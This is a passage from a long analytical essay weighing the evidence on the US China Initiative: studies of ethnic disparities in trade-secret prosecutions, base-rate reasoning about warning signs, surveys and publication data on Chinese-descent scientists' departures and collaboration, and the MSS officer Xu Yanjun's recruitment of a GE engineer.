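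The department said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state. Guo (2021) wrote in the MIT Technology Review article *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report* that Kim's figures directly contradicted this, because only 46% of his defendants had allegedly stolen for China. Both figures could be right, because the department's covered only economic espionage, which requires an intended benefit to a foreign government, while Kim's also covered ordinary trade secret theft. Only 31 of his 276 defendants were charged with economic espionage.

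### How far the studies can be trusted

The difference in sentences is striking, but Kim could not control for the seriousness of the crimes. He did not have the confidential reports that judges use in sentencing, so he could not tell whether defendants with Chinese names had stolen more valuable secrets.

His finding on possible innocence is more useful, but the "possibly innocent" group in the 2018 study included only ten defendants with Chinese names. Juries acquitted two of them, and prosecutors dropped the charges against the other eight. Kim used a one-sided statistical test, which checks only whether the rate was higher for defendants with Chinese names. The result would probably have missed the usual threshold for significance under the more common two-sided test, according to a rough calculation from his counts.

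Kim's search also missed some cases. Two court districts did not allow searches by type of charge, and another database contained 33 cases from other districts that he had not found. He saw no pattern in the missing cases and attributed them to clerical errors, so he treated the rest as a random sample, a reasonable but uncertain assumption.

Dropped charges do not establish that a defendant was innocent, because prosecutors may drop them in return for testimony or after a judge excludes key evidence. Kim acknowledges this in the body of the 2021 study, but in his summary of its findings he says that defendants with Asian names were more than twice as likely to be "falsely accused", which is a stronger claim than the data support. His estimate that as many as one in three Asian American defendants may have been falsely accused is weaker still, because he assumed that defendants were US citizens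 unless prosecutors had identified them as foreign.

The political scientist Mulvenon argues in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US* that Kim's methods were flawed and that nationality, not ethnicity, is the key variable. The distinction matters because a government may have a legitimate reason to look more closely at a foreign citizen whom another state can pressure. But nationality does not explain everything, since 57 of the 159 defendants with Chinese names in Fang and Li's data were US citizens. These citizens made up about 15% of all individual defendants, ten times the Chinese American share of the population, though part of that gap must reflect how many Chinese Americans work in technology.

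The biggest weakness of Kim's studies as evidence about the China Initiative is that they include none of its research-integrity cases, such as those against Anming Hu and Gang Chen, because prosecutors did not charge those scientists with stealing trade secrets. Only 3% of the cases in his 2021 study involved alleged theft from academic or government research institutions. This supports his view that universities were a poor place to look for stolen trade secrets, but it cannot show whether prosecutors treated Chinese and white professors differently.

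Lewis (2021), a law professor, also points out in *What We Know—and Know We Don’t Know—About Economic Espionage and Being ‘Chinese’* that defendants with Chinese and Western names escaped conviction at similar rates in the later part of Kim's data, because the Western rate had risen under President Trump. The best-known evidence of a gap therefore comes mostly from before the China Initiative.

### Whether prosecutors charged on weaker evidence

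Mike German, a former FBI agent, told Guo that the lower conviction rate for Asian defendants was "strong evidence" that prosecutors had charged them with less proof. Fang and Li tested this idea more carefully, using 253 Economic Espionage Act cases up to June 2021. Among defendants whose cases had ended, 30 of the 99 with Chinese names (30.3%) were acquitted or had their charges dismissed, compared with 39 of the 215 others (18.1%).

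The study uses an outcome test, a method the economist Gary Becker devised to detect prejudice. If prosecutors demand less evidence against one group, they will charge more people in that group whom they cannot convict. The test therefore compares how cases end rather than how many people prosecutors charge, so it does not require knowing which group steals more.

A difference in average conviction rates can mislead, because it can arise even when prosecutors hold everyone to the same standard. Suppose prosecutors charge anyone, of any background, whom they have at least a 60% chance of convicting. If most of the Western defendants are employees caught with company files on a memory stick, nearly all will be convicted. If many of the Chinese defendants are accused of more complicated schemes, with witnesses and documents overseas, a smaller share will be convicted.

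Fang and Li's main answer is a model in which potential thieves and prosecutors respond to each other. If prosecutors could convict suspects in one group more easily than in another, they would bring more charges there, people in that group would steal less, and the advantage would disappear. If prosecutors were equally willing to charge members of each group, conviction rates would eventually be the same for both. A lower rate for Chinese defendants would then mean that prosecutors were willing to charge them with a lower chance of conviction. Fang and Li admit that the test is only as credible as this model. The model relies on the strong assumption that potential thieves know their chances of being charged quite accurately.

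Fang and Li also looked at borderline cases alone, where the average should be less misleading. Chinese defendants were again more likely to go free, by about 12 percentage points. But Fang and Li identified borderline cases partly by their outcomes, for example when one defendant was convicted and another was cleared, and outcomes are what they were trying to explain.

The results also depend on assumptions about fugitives. Fang and Li left 33 of them out of the comparison, 24 of whom had Chinese names. If all 33 had been convicted at trial, the shares going free would have been 24% for Chinese defendants and 17% for everyone else, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance. That assumption is harsh, because some people who flee are innocent. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee, stayed in China for years after her indictment, but a jury acquitted her on every count when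 she stood trial in 2014.

Chinese Americans were about 13 percentage points more likely to go free than other US citizens, and their cases did not end significantly differently from those of Chinese nationals. This weakens the explanation that prosecutors had to charge Chinese suspects quickly, before they left the country. In Kim's 2021 study, one of 249 defendants released on bail fled, which also suggests that prosecutors can overestimate the risk of flight.

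Even if prosecutors did accept worse odds, prejudice is only one possible reason. A department that considers thefts for China especially harmful might take more risks to stop them, and this would count as prejudice under Fang and Li's test. A better test would compare defendants of different backgrounds only in cases where the theft allegedly benefited China. Fang and Li's data contain 137 Chinese defendants in such cases but only 46 others, probably too few for a firm answer.

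The gap after 2012 was about 17 points, although the evidence for it is statistically weak. Fang and Li found no significant gap before 2012. Together with Lewis's point about the Trump years, this suggests that the trouble may have been worst in President Obama's second term, when the department was under pressure to act against Chinese theft.

Two well-known prosecutions from those years failed. In 2014, federal agents arrested Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, over data on floods. Prosecutors added a false statement charge because she had told investigators that she last saw a former classmate in "I think, 2011", when they had last met in 2012. Prosecutors dropped the case, but she still lost her job. In May 2015, armed FBI agents arrested Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University, over an email to China that supposedly contained plans for a secret device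 called a pocket heater. The plans were for a different device, and anyone could look them up. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

Kim thinks implicit bias may explain such mistakes. An investigator who expects Chinese scientists to be spies may take an ambiguous email as proof. If agents had shown Xi the email before arresting him, he could have told them what it was. These cases show that prosecutors sometimes charged people of Chinese descent on poor evidence, but not how often they made the same mistake with other people.

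### Why a good warning sign still marks mostly innocent people

Membership in a talent program is an obvious warning sign for investigators to start with, but when very few people are guilty, most of the people flagged by even an accurate sign will be innocent.

Suppose that 1 researcher in 1,000 is passing secrets to China. Suppose also that a sign marks 90% of the guilty and wrongly marks 5% of everyone else. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real ones are unknown. Among 100,000 researchers, 100 are guilty, and the sign marks 90 of them. It also marks 5% of the 99,900 innocent researchers, or 4,995 people. The share of marked researchers who are guilty is therefore:

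90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

The sign is still useful, because a researcher who shows it is about 18 times as likely to be guilty as the average researcher. A university could reasonably use it to decide whose disclosure forms to check, since an unnecessary question does little harm. But if the FBI searched the home of every researcher who showed the sign, it would search the homes of about 55 innocent people for each spy it found.

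Membership in a talent program is a good reason to ask whether a scientist has declared a job, but it is weak evidence of theft. Evidence about her conduct can quickly strengthen the case for suspicion. If a second sign, such as copying hundreds of confidential files before resigning, were as accurate as membership and independent of it, about a quarter of the people with both signs would be guilty of theft.

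Ancestry is a far worse sign of spying because it marks many more innocent people. If it marked 90% of spies and 20% of innocent people, fewer than 1 in 200 of those marked would be spies. It would also add little information beyond program membership if most members were of Chinese descent. A scientist also cannot change her ancestry, though she can explain a job in Wuhan or correct a form.

Defenders of the department reply that China's government deliberately approaches people of Chinese descent. It has done so in some proven cases, which raises the chance that such a person has been approached but is much weaker evidence that the person agreed. How much a warning sign proves also depends heavily on how common guilt is in the group being investigated. If 1 person in 20 in some small group were guilty, and the same sign appeared in 90% of guilty people and 5% of innocent people, almost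 half of those who showed it would be guilty. An investigator might have grounds to assume such a rate for people who had secretly met a known intelligence officer, but not for a whole profession or ethnic group.

Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Guo that nobody knows how many people have attempted economic espionage, because the data cover only those who were caught. A study by the Cato Institute (2021) nonetheless weighed the costs and benefits of keeping out foreign-born spies. It found the danger too small to justify a measure as broad as a ban on travel and immigration from China, but large enough to justify continuing to exclude likely spies under existing law.

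This arithmetic may also help explain why the FBI's investigations of researchers had produced few convictions by early 2022, when the bureau had more than 2,000 China-related cases and was opening a new one every 12 hours. Lewis offers two explanations. The FBI may have investigated on reasonable grounds and carefully dropped the weak cases, or it may have investigated many people partly because of their connections to China. The public record doesn't show which was more common, but even a careful investigation can ruin a career.

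### The department's denials and the end of the program

The Justice Department consistently denied that it chose suspects by ethnicity. After the Xi and Sherry Chen cases collapsed, members of Congress asked for an investigation. The department replied in early 2016 that it had "received assurances" from the FBI and the prosecutors' offices that race, ethnicity and national origin had played no role. This was a weak inquiry, because it relied on the offices whose conduct was in question. Under the China Initiative, officials continued to say that they investigated people because of their conduct rather than their identity. In August 2021 the department said that it took concerns about discrimination seriously.

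Lewis agrees with the department that unequal effects do not prove discriminatory intent. But she thinks that denying deliberate profiling does not address unconscious bias, and that some officials made matters worse. When Andrew Lelling announced the charges against Gang Chen, a naturalized American, he said the case was "not just about greed, but about loyalty to China". The charges, which prosecutors later dropped, did not include spying or theft. The remark understandably alarmed other Chinese American scientists, though it does not show why agents began to investigate Chen.

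Matthew Olsen took over the department's national security division in late 2021 and soon began a review of the initiative. He announced its end on February 23, 2022, in a speech at George Mason University, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). But he said that China's government "stands apart" from other hostile states, and that the department would keep pursuing that government's spies, hackers and agents.

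Olsen said he believed that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions, but he did not present this as a finding. He called the review forward-looking, and its main question was whether the program still suited the department's needs. He accepted that grouping cases under a China label had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China, or viewed people with ties to the country differently. He did not say that the perception was accurate or offer evidence that it was false, so both critics who cite the speech as a confession of profiling and defenders who cite it as an exoneration are wrong.

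Olsen replaced the initiative with a Strategy for Countering Nation-State Threats, which also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. The more practical change for researchers was that officials in Washington would supervise research-integrity cases. They would consider the evidence of intent, whether the omission was material, the connection to national or economic security, and whether a civil or administrative penalty was enough. A scientist who voluntarily corrected an old disclosure and settled any related inquiry by her funding agency would be less likely to face prosecution. *Discarding ‘China Initiative’ Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security* (Ambrose, 2022) argues that this set a higher bar for criminal cases against academics.

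Olsen did not apply the higher bar to pending cases. He said the department stood behind them, according to an NPR report carried by WFDD (2022). One pending case, Franklin Tao's, went to trial weeks later.

Some lawyers expected little to change, including Brandon Van Grack, a former national security prosecutor, who predicted "minimal impact" in an interview summarized in Morrison Foerster's *DOJ's 'China Initiative' Is Dead*. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected that the department's rules on the use of race, which predated the initiative, still had loopholes for national security and border work. This objection addresses targeting more directly than Olsen's reforms, which raised the standard for charging researchers but still let agents open investigations under the old rules.

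### Revival attempts and enforcement in 2025–2026

Some members of Congress wanted the program back. In July 2024 a House committee approved a spending bill that would have directed the department to re-establish it, although the Senate's version had no such provision. That September the House passed a separate bill to create a similar program called the "CCP Initiative", after the Chinese Communist Party. The Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended.

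There is a serious case for tougher enforcement. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), published by the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes an "elaborate espionage ecosystem" of hacking, theft by employees and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. It also accepts that the movement of talent is a legitimate and even beneficial part of innovation. The government could respond to such threats without reviving the China Initiative, since the laws on trade secrets and economic espionage never depended on it.

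Some defense lawyers think the government has already revived the China Initiative in practice. *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026), published in June, reports on a panel hosted by the Asian American Scholar Forum. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who had defended Gang Chen, described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of scientists linked to China. He said he had many clients under investigation, and that agents had searched some of their homes and officers had stopped others at the border. Most of the investigations had not yet led to charges.

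Fisher is well placed to notice a change, but he gave no figures, and he hears from people in trouble. A rise in his caseload could reflect a national increase, his reputation after the Chen case, or both. It also would not show whether agents had good reasons for the searches.

Seth's article also mentions Wang Danhao, a Chinese semiconductor researcher who died at the University of Michigan in March 2026, shortly after federal law enforcement officers questioned him. The timing does not establish why he died or whether he was suspected of a crime. Judging the case fairly would require the government's account of why officers questioned him and what happened in the interview, as well as the findings of the investigation into his death.

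Some of the new investigations may never lead to charges, and studies like Kim's will miss those because they rely on court records. The FBI could publish, without naming anyone, how many investigations of researchers it opens and closes each year, what prompted them, and the ethnicity and citizenship of the people investigated. These figures would be better evidence on targeting and unequal effects than any conviction rate.

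## What surveys and publication data show about recruits and about deterrence

Court records cover only scientists who were charged, so they leave out most recruits and many scientists who changed their plans after 2018 without ever meeting an FBI agent. Economists and sociologists have studied both groups with surveys and with publication records, which list authors' affiliations, co-authors and often funders.

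### Who accepts an offer

The most detailed study of recruits covers the Young Thousand Talents program, the youth track of the Thousand Talents Plan. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang published it in *Science* in January 2023. They compared the scientists who accepted an offer in the first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013, with 73 who declined. *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary from Stanford University's center on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), gives the number who accepted as 399. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) and other press accounts give 339, so one figure is probably a typing error.

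The recruits were good scientists. More than half had doctorates from the world's top 100 science and engineering programs, and they published an average of 2.39 papers a year before they moved. That rate put them in roughly the top 15% of early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames. Those who declined offers published somewhat more, averaging 2.93 papers a year, which put them in the top 10%.

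The two groups differed much more in the jobs they already had. Of those who declined, 89% held faculty posts abroad, compared with 14% of those who accepted. Those who declined also had about $30,000 a year in research grants, compared with about $4,400 for those who accepted. Inside Higher Ed reported that the program offered a tax-free payment of 500,000 yuan and 1 to 3 million yuan to start a laboratory. That offer gave professors with their own laboratories little reason to move, but postdocs working in someone else's laboratory might not get a better one.

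Even the scientists who declined had been interested enough to let a Chinese employer nominate them. The comparison therefore omits scientists who never considered the program, probably including some of the strongest.

A postdoc who moves to China to run a laboratory is taking a career step that postdocs everywhere hope to take. She may know about her old laboratory's unpublished results, so her junior rank doesn't rule out theft. But she usually has no American laboratory to duplicate and no large grant of her own whose funder she could deceive about a second job. The program also required full-time work in China, so Shi and his colleagues did not study the part-time recruits who have worried American officials most, such as Charles Lieber, who ran a large Harvard laboratory while under contract in Wuhan.

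### What recruits did after they moved

To measure the program's effect, Shi and his colleagues matched each recruit with a scientist who had stayed abroad. The two had attended the same doctoral institution in the same field at about the same time, and had similar early records, according to HKU (2023), a press release from the University of Hong Kong. After moving, the recruits published 27% more papers than their matches, and 144% more as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory.

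Funding and team size explain much of this. When the researchers adjusted for both, the recruits had 1.4 times as many last-author papers as their matches, down from 2.4 times, and barely more papers in total. The gains were largest in fields that need expensive laboratories, such as chemistry and the life sciences, and did not appear in mathematics or theoretical physics.

Some recruits might have done well anywhere. The program's reviewers presumably chose people partly for promise that a publication list does not capture, and matching recruits to scientists with similar publication records cannot remove that advantage. In *Bootstrapping Science?*, a preliminary draft on the same program, Ash, Cai and colleagues (2022) found no overall effect on recruits' productivity after six years, because an initial drop canceled out a later recovery. The evidence is therefore fairly clear about whom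 the program attracted but much less clear about how far it improved their work.

A newer study by Shihang Ru and three colleagues (2026) uses more than 600,000 papers in highly selective journals to track returning scientists, whether or not they joined a program. They counted 31 ethnically Chinese scientists who moved to China from abroad in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. More than half of the nearly 10,000 who moved over the whole period came from the United States.

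Strong scientists also became more likely to return to China. From 2003 to 2022, the gap in return rates between the better-cited half of Chinese scientists in the United States and the rest grew by about 3 percentage points. Nearly all of that change came from chemistry. Chemists who returned later outperformed similar scientists who had stayed in the United States, while life scientists who returned fell behind.

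Ru and colleagues also found that local scientists' work improved after they collaborated with a returnee, by about 15% on a citation-based measure after three years. Belton Fleisher, an economist at Ohio State University, and his co-authors found a minimal or negative effect on the faculty colleagues of Young Thousand Talents recruits. These two results are compatible, since sharing a department with a recruit is different from writing a paper with one. But Ru and colleagues also report gains among people who only worked at the same institution as returnees, which is harder to reconcile with Fleisher's result.

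These studies cover very little AI research. Ru and colleagues used journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, along with some general science journals, while AI researchers publish mostly at conferences. Individual cases are easy to find. Song-Chun Zhu, a leading computer vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced his return to China in 2019 and went on to head an AI institute at Peking University. But a few well-known cases do not show whether AI researchers are more likely than chemists to go, or whether the best ones are.

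### Lists of departures

Journalists have tried to track the better-known moves. A 2025 CNN story carried by KEYT, a California television station, reported that at least 85 scientists had left the United States for full-time posts in China since the start of 2024, including more than half a dozen AI experts. In July 2026 the New York Post counted at least 105 departures since 2024. A technology news site reposted the article as *China lures away at least 105 American scientific minds* (2026).

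Such lists have no comparison group, so a reader cannot tell whether 105 is more than in earlier years, how many scientists moved the other way, or how many turned down similar offers. The lists also miss most people, since Ru and colleagues counted over a thousand returnees in 2022 alone. Scientists who make the news are likely to be unusually prominent, so these lists will make it look as if China mainly attracts stars.

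The Post calls the people on its list defectors, although most appear to have changed jobs openly. They include Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry and left Berkeley for Tsinghua University in July 2026 to lead an institute that uses AI to find new materials. The Post also describes the arrest of four members of one biologist's laboratory, but acknowledges that there is no evidence he was involved.

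Charles Lieber is also on the list. After he was convicted of lying about his Chinese ties, he became the founding director of a research institute in Shenzhen funded by the Chinese government. The Post claims that he will lead a race to build an "AI super-soldier", but cites only one of its own articles. It also says that he was promised $900,000 to defect. That figure almost certainly comes from the Wuhan contract he held while working at Harvard, and seems to include his $150,000 in yearly expenses twice.

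### What scientists feared

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which the journal PNAS published in 2023, is the best-known survey on the effects of enforcement. It covered 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities and was conducted for the Asian American Scholar Forum between December 2021 and March 2022. While the survey was under way, Gang Chen's case collapsed and the Justice Department announced the end of the China Initiative.

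About 42% of respondents were afraid to conduct research, and 65% worried about collaborating with China. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% had considered no longer applying for them. Most of those who wanted to avoid grants said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. About 61% of respondents had thought about leaving the United States, and 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

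The most widely repeated figure is that 72% did not feel safe as researchers. This combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure.

The survey's response rate is unknown because the forum asked its members and 11 professional associations to forward the invitation. Scientists who felt threatened had more reason to answer, and respondents knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both problems would exaggerate the harm.

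Two other surveys had results similar to the forum's, though they also have weaknesses. A University of Michigan team surveyed members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities and got 295 responses, a rate of 32%. About 59% felt unsafe, but only 32% had thought about moving to Asia, compared with about 46% in the forum's survey. A University of Arizona survey had a response rate of under 7%, but it included scientists who were not of Chinese descent. Ethnic Chinese scientists were significantly more likely than the others to avoid federal funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance*. Together the surveys are good evidence that many scientists were afraid, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

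In the forum's survey, respondents named anti-Asian violence (65%) almost as often as government investigations (67%) as a reason for feeling unsafe. The pandemic had worsened anti-Asian hostility, and 83% of respondents had been insulted outside work in the previous year. Those who had been insulted were more likely to consider leaving. After Xie and colleagues adjusted for insults, respondents who were afraid about their research were still more likely to consider leaving.

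Thinking about leaving is also common and requires no commitment. In March 2025, the journal *Nature* polled more than 1,600 researchers in the United States, and about 75% were considering leaving, according to *China in Transition*, published by RIETI, a Japanese government research institute. That poll was about the second Trump administration's treatment of science in general. The result suggests that a figure like 61% can reflect unhappiness with a government as much as a plan to move.

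Universities had also become less encouraging of collaboration in China. Of the respondents who answered the question, 80% said their university had encouraged it before 2018, and only 3.4% said it still did. The drop is large even if respondents remembered the earlier years too fondly. Scientists whose universities had once praised their links to China could tell from this change that those links had become a problem, even if they never heard from the FBI.

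About 42% of respondents had received disclosure inquiries from their own institutions in the previous two years. After adjusting for fear and other factors, the researchers found that those scientists were no more likely than others to consider leaving or avoiding grants. This adjustment would hide any effect that inquiries had by making scientists afraid. Still, the result gives some reason to hope that universities can ask about foreign jobs without driving people away.

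### How many left

Xie and colleagues used a database of scientific papers to count actual departures, looking for authors with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later published only from elsewhere. They found that 19,955 such people left for any country between 2010 and 2021, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. Departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began.

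But departures had been rising for years before that. The totals and growth rates below are calculated from the yearly counts of moves to China in Xie and colleagues' 2022 preprint.

| Year | Moves to China, all fields | Growth over three years | Engineering and computer science | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 297 | | 57 | |
| 2012 | 490 | 65% | 85 | 49% |
| 2015 | 715 | 46% | 110 | 29% |
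| 2018 | 1,062 | 49% | 196 | 78% |
| 2021 | 1,490 | 40% | 298 | 52% |

The China Initiative began in November 2018, so the last row covers the period when enforcement could have affected moves to China. Moves rose by 347, or 49%, between 2015 and 2018. Another rise of 347 would have brought them to 1,409 in 2021, and another rise of 49% would have brought them to about 1,577. The actual number lies between the two, so these counts do not clearly show that enforcement sped up moves. The engineering and computer science column is the closest thing here to data on AI, but it also includes specialists in civil engineering and paper manufacturing.

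The 2021 figure may also be too high. A scientist with jobs in both countries might publish one paper in 2021 with only her Chinese address, then use her American address again in 2022. Because the data stop in 2021, she would look as if she had left. But the pandemic made it very hard to move to China in 2020 and 2021, so some people who wanted to leave may have had to wait. Either error could easily be as large as the effect itself.

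Scientists also had good reasons to go to China that were unrelated to prosecution. Xie and colleagues mention fast-growing research budgets, high pay, prestige and capable assistants. They add that those who returned were a very small share of Chinese American scientists.

### Effects on collaboration and output

Two studies measure what happened to scientists who mostly stayed where they were. Both use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change over the same years in a similar group less exposed to the policy. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between their changes is the effect of the policy.

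| Study | Exposed group | Comparison group | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with past co-authors in China | 78,086 with past co-authors only in other foreign countries | About −2% | About −10% |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on US co-authors | 17,858 who relied on European co-authors | About −1% | About −6% |

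*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of the inquiries that NIH began in 2018 on 35,140 scientists with a history of working with China. Few of them were under investigation themselves, which makes a drop of 10% striking.

Citations to new papers fell in both groups because recent papers have had less time to be cited. On PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, the logarithm of the average count fell by 0.97 for the exposed group and 0.88 for the others, a difference of about 9%. Adjusting for earlier productivity and for whether a scientist was Asian brought the estimate to about 10%. The exposed scientists had been cited more than three times as often to begin with, but giving more weight to comparable scientists produced almost the same result. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers were worse or other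 scientists had become less willing to cite them.

The pandemic is the most obvious alternative explanation for the decline. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and leaving out papers about COVID-19 did not change the result. But closed borders and laboratories may have hurt a scientist with partners in Wuhan more than one with partners in Toronto, and the method cannot fully separate that harm from the effect of the inquiries. In May 2020 the United States also barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to military-linked institutions, which would have hurt the same laboratories.

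Jia and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes by comparing fields. The decline was larger in fields where NIH funded more of the research, as expected if the inquiries caused it. But it was even more closely related to how much a field collaborated with China, which a pandemic or a visa ban could also explain. Universities with publicly reported investigations fared no worse than others. This could mean that fear spread everywhere, or that much of the decline had another cause.

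Interviews with 12 scientists support the idea that the inquiries caused some of the harm. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had almost completely closed their laboratory. Others no longer started projects with Chinese partners because any reporting error might bring intense scrutiny. Some had lost access to equipment or good students. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this was, but the caution the scientists described would reduce a laboratory's output.

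*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in China. Researchers who had relied on American co-authors published about 9% fewer papers in top journals after 2018 than they otherwise would have. They replaced the Americans with less highly cited co-authors from elsewhere. The best Chinese researchers lost the most, as did those in fields that Americans dominate.

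Everyone in this comparison worked in China, so Chinese lockdowns affected both groups. The pandemic is therefore a weaker explanation here than in the American study, although travel to the United States and Europe did not reopen in the same way. The researchers also found no similar break when they tested 2010 as a false start date for the policy. But the two groups often had different trends before 2018 unless the researchers adjusted for field, seniority and other characteristics, so the result depends on those adjustments. A similar study by Li and Wang (2024) found a considerably smaller effect.

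Aghion and colleagues use "China Initiative" to mean all the restrictions on collaboration that the Trump administration introduced in 2018, including the NIH inquiries, so their estimate does not separate out the harm done by the prosecutions. They also roughly calculated that losing American partners reduced China's top-journal papers by about 20% and all its papers by 4%. They call the national effect modest, which fits the 4% figure much better than the 20% one. China's output of top papers kept growing despite the loss.

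### Whether enforcement helped the programs it opposed

Critics of the China Initiative argue that it helped China recruit scientists by pushing them to leave the United States. When Zhu announced his return, an article thanking Donald Trump for sending top scientists home circulated widely on Chinese social media. Jia and colleagues found some evidence that scientists with Chinese collaborators became more likely than others to leave the United States after 2018.

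That is plausible for some people, but no one has shown that it happened on a large scale. Moves to China were already rising quickly, and none of the migration studies recorded whether the people who left had joined a talent program. The Young Thousand Talents recruits mostly moved because they wanted their own laboratories, and they did so years before the China Initiative. Fewer Chinese students enrolled in American doctoral programs, but some of those the initiative discouraged chose other English-speaking countries rather than China.

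Defenders can reply that enforcement also stopped people from holding hidden second jobs. Xie and colleagues cite a report in *Nature* that the number of authors who listed employers in both countries had fallen sharply by 2021. Jia and colleagues found that citations to papers with Chinese funding fell especially far among Asian scientists who had worked with China. New NIH cases have also become rare. One would expect all of this if scientists were giving up Chinese posts and grants, or at least declining new ones.

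But a job listed on a published paper is already public, and a scientist can stop listing a Chinese university on her papers without leaving the job. Some scientists may have become more secretive. Others may have given up posts that were legal and approved by their American universities. From early 2020, China's closed borders also made it almost impossible to spend two months a year in a laboratory there. Chinese funders were changing their terms too, and by 2021 the natural science foundation's overseas fund for young scientists required winners to give up their foreign jobs.

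Both sides could be right about different people. A professor with a part-time post in Wuhan could respond to the prosecutions by resigning from it, which would end her divided loyalties, while a colleague in the same position could move to China for good and take decades of experience with her. Lieber eventually moved to China, but by then he had a criminal record and probably few good offers in the United States. Researchers could use old public lists of Thousand Talents members to trace what happened to those who had American jobs in 2018, and compare them with similar scientists who had second jobs in Europe.

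## How intelligence services find and recruit experts

Surveys and publication records reveal little about spying because people don't disclose work for an intelligence service in them. The best public evidence comes from a few criminal trials. The most detailed was the trial of Xu Yanjun, the officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) who asked Ji Chaoqun for background reports on aviation scientists.

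James Olson, a former CIA chief of counterintelligence, testified for the prosecution at Xu's trial that all intelligence services recruit through the same step-by-step process, known as the recruitment cycle. The names of the steps vary, but a common version has five.

| Stage | What the officer does | What a scientist might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Looks for people with useful knowledge or access | Nothing, or a new contact request |
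| Assessing | Learns what she knows, what she wants and how careful she is | Friendly questions about her work, colleagues and family |
| Developing | Builds a relationship and gets her used to small paid favors | An invitation, a free trip, a fee for a talk or short report |
| Recruiting | Asks for something she is not allowed to give | A request for internal or unpublished material |
| Handling | Sets tasks, pays her and keeps the contact secret | Instructions about phones, accounts and meeting places |

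The first three stages can look exactly like ordinary academic activity, and the officer may not reveal who he is even in the fourth. Recruiters sometimes hide their affiliation so that recruits can plausibly deny knowing whom they worked for, according to the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*.

Some people spy without being recruited. Dongfan Chung, an aerospace engineer who worked on the space shuttle in California, sent classified documents to a professor in China in 1979, then wrote to ask what else he could do for his homeland. A court convicted him 30 years later. *China's spy network in the Golden State*, a Los Angeles Times article by Winton and Jarvie (2026), includes his case among the earliest in the state.

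### Xu Yanjun and the GE engineer

Xu joined the MSS in 2003 and became a deputy division director in its Jiangsu provincial branch, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. In *United States v. Xu*, Judge Davis (2024) describes the routine he and his colleagues followed from 2013 to 2018. They invited experts from foreign aviation companies to lecture in China and paid for their travel and time. Before each visit, Xu met Chinese engineers from state-owned companies or the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics to find out what they wanted to know. The engineers met the visitor and afterward judged how valuable the information was and what to ask for next.

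Xu generally looked for people with connections to China. In March 2017 a man calling himself Chen Feng wrote on LinkedIn to David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati who specialized in composite fan blades for aircraft engines. Chen said he ran the Nanjing university's international exchange office and invited Zheng to give a talk. Zheng was already planning to visit his family in China, so he accepted. He warned Chen that he could not discuss his work for GE or share its proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation.

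The officers could already tell from these replies that Zheng was willing to come and knew the legal limits. Before leaving, he moved closer to those limits by downloading five export-controlled GE training files without permission and saving them on his personal computer.

In China, Chen introduced Zheng to Xu, who was using the name "Qu Hui" and posing as a director of Jiangsu's provincial science association. After the talk, Chen gave Zheng $3,500 for his expenses and the presentation, and Xu told him he was welcome to come back and give more talks. Up to this point, the contact looked like a slightly generous speaking engagement.

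Taking the files to China was dangerous even if Zheng did not intend to share them. Xu and other MSS officers hacked or copied computers in his guests' hotel rooms while the guests were at dinner, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. The department did not say this happened to Zheng, but a visitor could lose a company's designs this way without being recruited or even noticing.

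Xu also used people who already worked near his target. In 2013 he had an insider at a French engine maker's plant in China put malware on the work computer of a colleague visiting from France. This way, Xu could try to get into the company's network in France without the visitor's cooperation.

The FBI began to investigate Zheng's trip and interviewed him in November 2017. Davis does not explain what first drew the bureau's attention. Zheng agreed to cooperate in return for a promise not to prosecute him, and on the FBI's instructions he told Xu he would like to do another exchange.

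In January 2018 Xu asked for information on "system specification, design process". With GE's help, the FBI had a two-page company document sent to him, with a label warning that the contents were proprietary. Despite the warning, Xu asked for a list of all the files on Zheng's work computer and explained how to make one. He then asked Zheng to copy the files onto a portable drive and to bring the computer to Europe, where Zheng claimed to have a business trip. He told Zheng not to send sensitive material from his GE email account and suggested meeting in a coffee shop, where other GE employees would not see them.

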